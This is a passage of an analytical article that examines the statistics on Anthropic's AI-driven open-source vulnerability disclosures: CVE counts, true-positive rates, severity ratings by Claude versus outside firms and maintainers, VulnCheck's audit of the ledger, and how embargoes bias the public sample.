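The totals cover 680 open-source projects of all kinds, so they provide little information about browsers or Linux. The dashboard lists about 95 public CVEs. More than a third are in three projects: wolfSSL (an encryption library), FreeRDP (a remote-desktop program) and LibreOffice.

Two of the CVEs, the futex and epoll flaws, are in the Linux kernel. None is in a browser engine, though the closest is an overflow in NSS, a library that Firefox uses for encrypted connections. The flaw in the WebAssembly runtime wasm-micro-runtime appears only in a separate list of GitHub advisories.

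The dashboard omits the 271 bugs that Mozilla found in its own code with Mythos Preview, because it tracks reports made under Anthropic's disclosure policy, which applies to vulnerabilities that Anthropic discovers. SecurityWeek noted in May that Anthropic had done much of the scanning behind its open-source totals. By then, the roughly 50 partners with access to the model had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software, and Anthropic counts those separately.

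This doesn't explain every omission. The CVE list leaves out the 22 Firefox vulnerabilities that Anthropic itself found with Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The NFS flaw in Linux is missing too, although it has a CVE and Anthropic has published its own record of it. The list's count of two Linux CVEs is therefore a minimum.

An outside count also suggests that the dashboard is incomplete. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, nearly twice the 230 that Anthropic counts. VulnCheck searched CVE records, GitHub advisories and Linux kernel commits as well as Anthropic's ledger. It found evidence of exploitation for only two of the 442, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. This is weak evidence of exaggeration, because bugs are reported privately so that they can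 be fixed before attackers use them.

### What counts as a true positive

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be true positives, a label that also covers duplicates and bugs the maintainer won't fix.

A test of OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects, shows how much the definition of a true positive can matter. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that penetration testers checked 97 findings rated high or critical. One was invalid, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure. The true positive rate would be 99% by the dashboard's definition, which counts duplicates, but only 88% of the findings were worth reporting.

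The 94.2% rate also applies only to the sixth of candidates that the firms have reviewed. Those are not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look high or critical in severity. Applying the rate to all 37,966 candidates would give almost 36,000 real bugs, but there is no evidence for that number.

The rate has risen from 91.4% in August, but better findings can't fully explain the increase. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) lists 5,008 reviewed findings for August, 4,576 of them valid. By November the reviewed total had grown by 1,368 and the valid total by 1,433. If every newly reviewed finding had been valid, the rate would have reached only 93.2%. Anthropic or the firms must have reclassified some older findings or dropped them from the count. Anthropic's list of changes between updates does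 not mention this.

Maintainers' experience of unreviewed reports varies a lot. Daniel Stenberg of curl received 45 reports from Anthropic (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of the 34 he had dealt with by 6 November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and, according to VulnCheck, the other nine were awaiting assessment. But Anton Arapov of OpenSSL told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people".

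VulnCheck says the curl reports came from OSS Scanner, which sends out findings that no person has reviewed. The 94.2% rate therefore doesn't cover them, although VulnCheck uses them to question it. They are better evidence about the unreviewed reports, which make up 63% of all the reports Anthropic has sent.

### Disagreements about severity

Anthropic compares the outside firms' severity ratings with Claude's for 1,868 findings:

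| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (302) | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High (1,128) | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium (404) | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low (34) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The two ratings match exactly in 88% of cases. If Claude and the firms had assigned their ratings at random, while using each rating as often as they did, they would have matched about 46% of the time.

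Agreement was much worse on the bugs Claude rated "critical". The firms upheld only 170 of those 302 ratings, or 56%. They moved most of the others down one step to "high", but rated 14 "low". Anthropic says this is because Claude doesn't know each project's own rules for rating severity, which the firms take into account.

The 88% probably overstates the agreement, because it covers only findings in Anthropic's ledger, which are those it has reported or plans to report. In May Anthropic published figures for a broader group of 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real but rated only 1,094 of those, or 69%, as high or critical. The equivalent share in the November table is 96%. Anthropic reports serious bugs first, so many findings that a firm downgraded probably never entered the ledger, though Claude may also have become better at rating bugs.

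The same problem affects Anthropic's headline numbers. In May it announced 6,202 vulnerabilities in open-source software that Claude had rated high or critical severity. Based on the reviews, it expected nearly 3,900 of them to be confirmed as high or critical.

Maintainers disagree with Claude's severity ratings more than the firms do. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

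Maintainers know how people use their software, so their ratings deserve a lot of weight. But they may be reluctant to call a flaw in their own work critical, and people who fix bugs sometimes rate them too low. Red Hat arguably did so when it rated the epoll flaw medium despite a working root exploit. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, complains that Anthropic does not publish the CVSS metrics behind its ratings. These standard metrics cover details such as whether an attacker needs an account, and outsiders could use them to see where Claude and a maintainer disagreed about a bug.

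### VulnCheck's audit

Garrity's comparison of severity ratings was part of an audit of Anthropic's ledger. When the audit was published on 8 September, the ledger had 2,736 entries, of which 202 were marked as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and two as duplicates. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. That may explain the audit's sharp tone, but it does not make the figures wrong.

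Garrity argued that a ledger with more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones casts doubt on the true positive rate. This is a poor test, since a withdrawal may reflect only an edit, and the number of fixes depends on how fast maintainers work.

A better criticism is that maintainers had already patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them. Garrity expects this to happen more often as unreported findings get older. Anthropic has since introduced a way to mark patch dates it published in error, so a few of the 18 could be mistakes. Anthropic counts a finding as patched only if the patch came after the report, so findings patched earlier should not inflate the total of 629.

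The audit also found that Anthropic's totals did not match. The dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The list of CVEs had 70 entries, while the main ledger showed 82. For GitHub advisories, the figures were 49 and 77. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger with AI and had not reviewed it enough.

Publication delays may explain part of the first gap. The ledger appears to mark a finding as fixed only once its details are public, since Garrity could see which project each of the 202 belonged to. But the dashboard of 26 August already listed the 421 patches, so by 2 November each was at least 68 days old, well past the usual 45-day wait before publication. The ledger still marked only 217 findings as fixed. Unless Anthropic removed many of the 421 from its count, about 200 were either overdue for publication or wrongly labelled.

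VulnCheck's follow-up in November is less reliable. It states that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes after September, but that figure is the increase in ledger entries labelled "fixed". The dashboard's count of patched findings rose by 208 over the same period. VulnCheck also describes all 7,349 ledger entries as "made public", although most reveal neither the project nor the bug.

The ledger listed 1,654 duplicates in November. That label covers only repeats of Anthropic's own findings, so the count is no evidence of how often different people find the same bug. VulnCheck misreads this figure too, taking it as proof that other people were finding the bugs first.

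The totals show that Anthropic sent maintainers many duplicates. Its counts of reports sent, reports acknowledged and reports sent without outside review were all lower on 2 November than on 2 October. Anthropic explained that it had found many duplicates among its reported findings and stopped counting them. According to Poireault, Anthropic said in early October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports in bulk, while the November dashboard counts 3,225 sent directly. If the two figures describe the same reports, about a third were duplicates or findings that Anthropic later withdrew. Maintainers had to read those reports before Anthropic removed them from the total.

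### How an embargo biases the sample

Totals are useful partly because the bugs that become public are not typical of all the bugs found. Suppose an AI system finds 100 bugs, of which 20 are severe. Maintainers fix the severe ones first, so after a few months they have patched and published 60% of the severe bugs and 10% of the others. The public sees 12 severe bugs and 8 others. Only 20% of the system's findings are severe, but a reader who judged from the published bugs alone would estimate 60%, even if every report were accurate.

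The bias can also make severe bugs look rarer than they are. If severe bugs were harder to fix, only 10% of them might become public, compared with 60% of the rest. With 20 severe bugs among 100, the public would then see 2 severe bugs out of 50, or 4%.

Anthropic's figures from May look more like the first case. Maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs it had reported, compared with 22 (2%) of the other 1,066. High- and critical-severity bugs therefore made up 33% of the reports but 77% of the patched bugs.

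Maintainers may have fixed the serious bugs sooner partly because someone had already checked them and written a clear report. About three-quarters of the reports that outside firms had reviewed were rated high or critical severity, compared with 15% of the unreviewed ones.

Anthropic rates about 55% of the CVEs on its November list as high or critical. That share is higher than the 27% of May candidates that Claude rated high or critical, but lower than the 76% of findings that outside firms rated that way in the severity comparison. These comparisons are rough because the ratings come from different assessors, but they show that selection starts before any embargo, when Anthropic decides which candidates to review.

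The public record probably makes AI findings look more severe on average than they are, but understates the difficulty of the attacks by leaving out the most sophisticated exploits. Exploit chains, the most impressive attacks, tend to stay secret longest because every flaw in them needs a fix first. Flaws that require a change to a technical standard also take longer to fix. The record also makes the models look more accurate than they are, because a false alarm rarely leads to a patch or an advisory.

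Outsiders can correct for this bias if they know what share of each group has become public. In the first example, dividing the 12 severe bugs by 0.6 and the 8 others by 0.1 recovers the original 20 and 80. Readers can filter the totals on Anthropic's dashboard by severity, so they can make a rough correction for open-source software as a whole. They can't do this for Linux or browsers, because Anthropic does not break down its secret findings by project. Mozilla avoided the problem for Firefox by publishing severity totals for all 271 bugs while most of the reports were still closed.

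A strictly enforced deadline would also reduce the bias, because bugs would become public whether or not anyone had fixed them. Anthropic has promised to publish its overdue high- and critical-severity reports. These will be the first large group of its findings to become public because a deadline passed, so they should give a better picture of the serious bugs that maintainers have been slow to fix.
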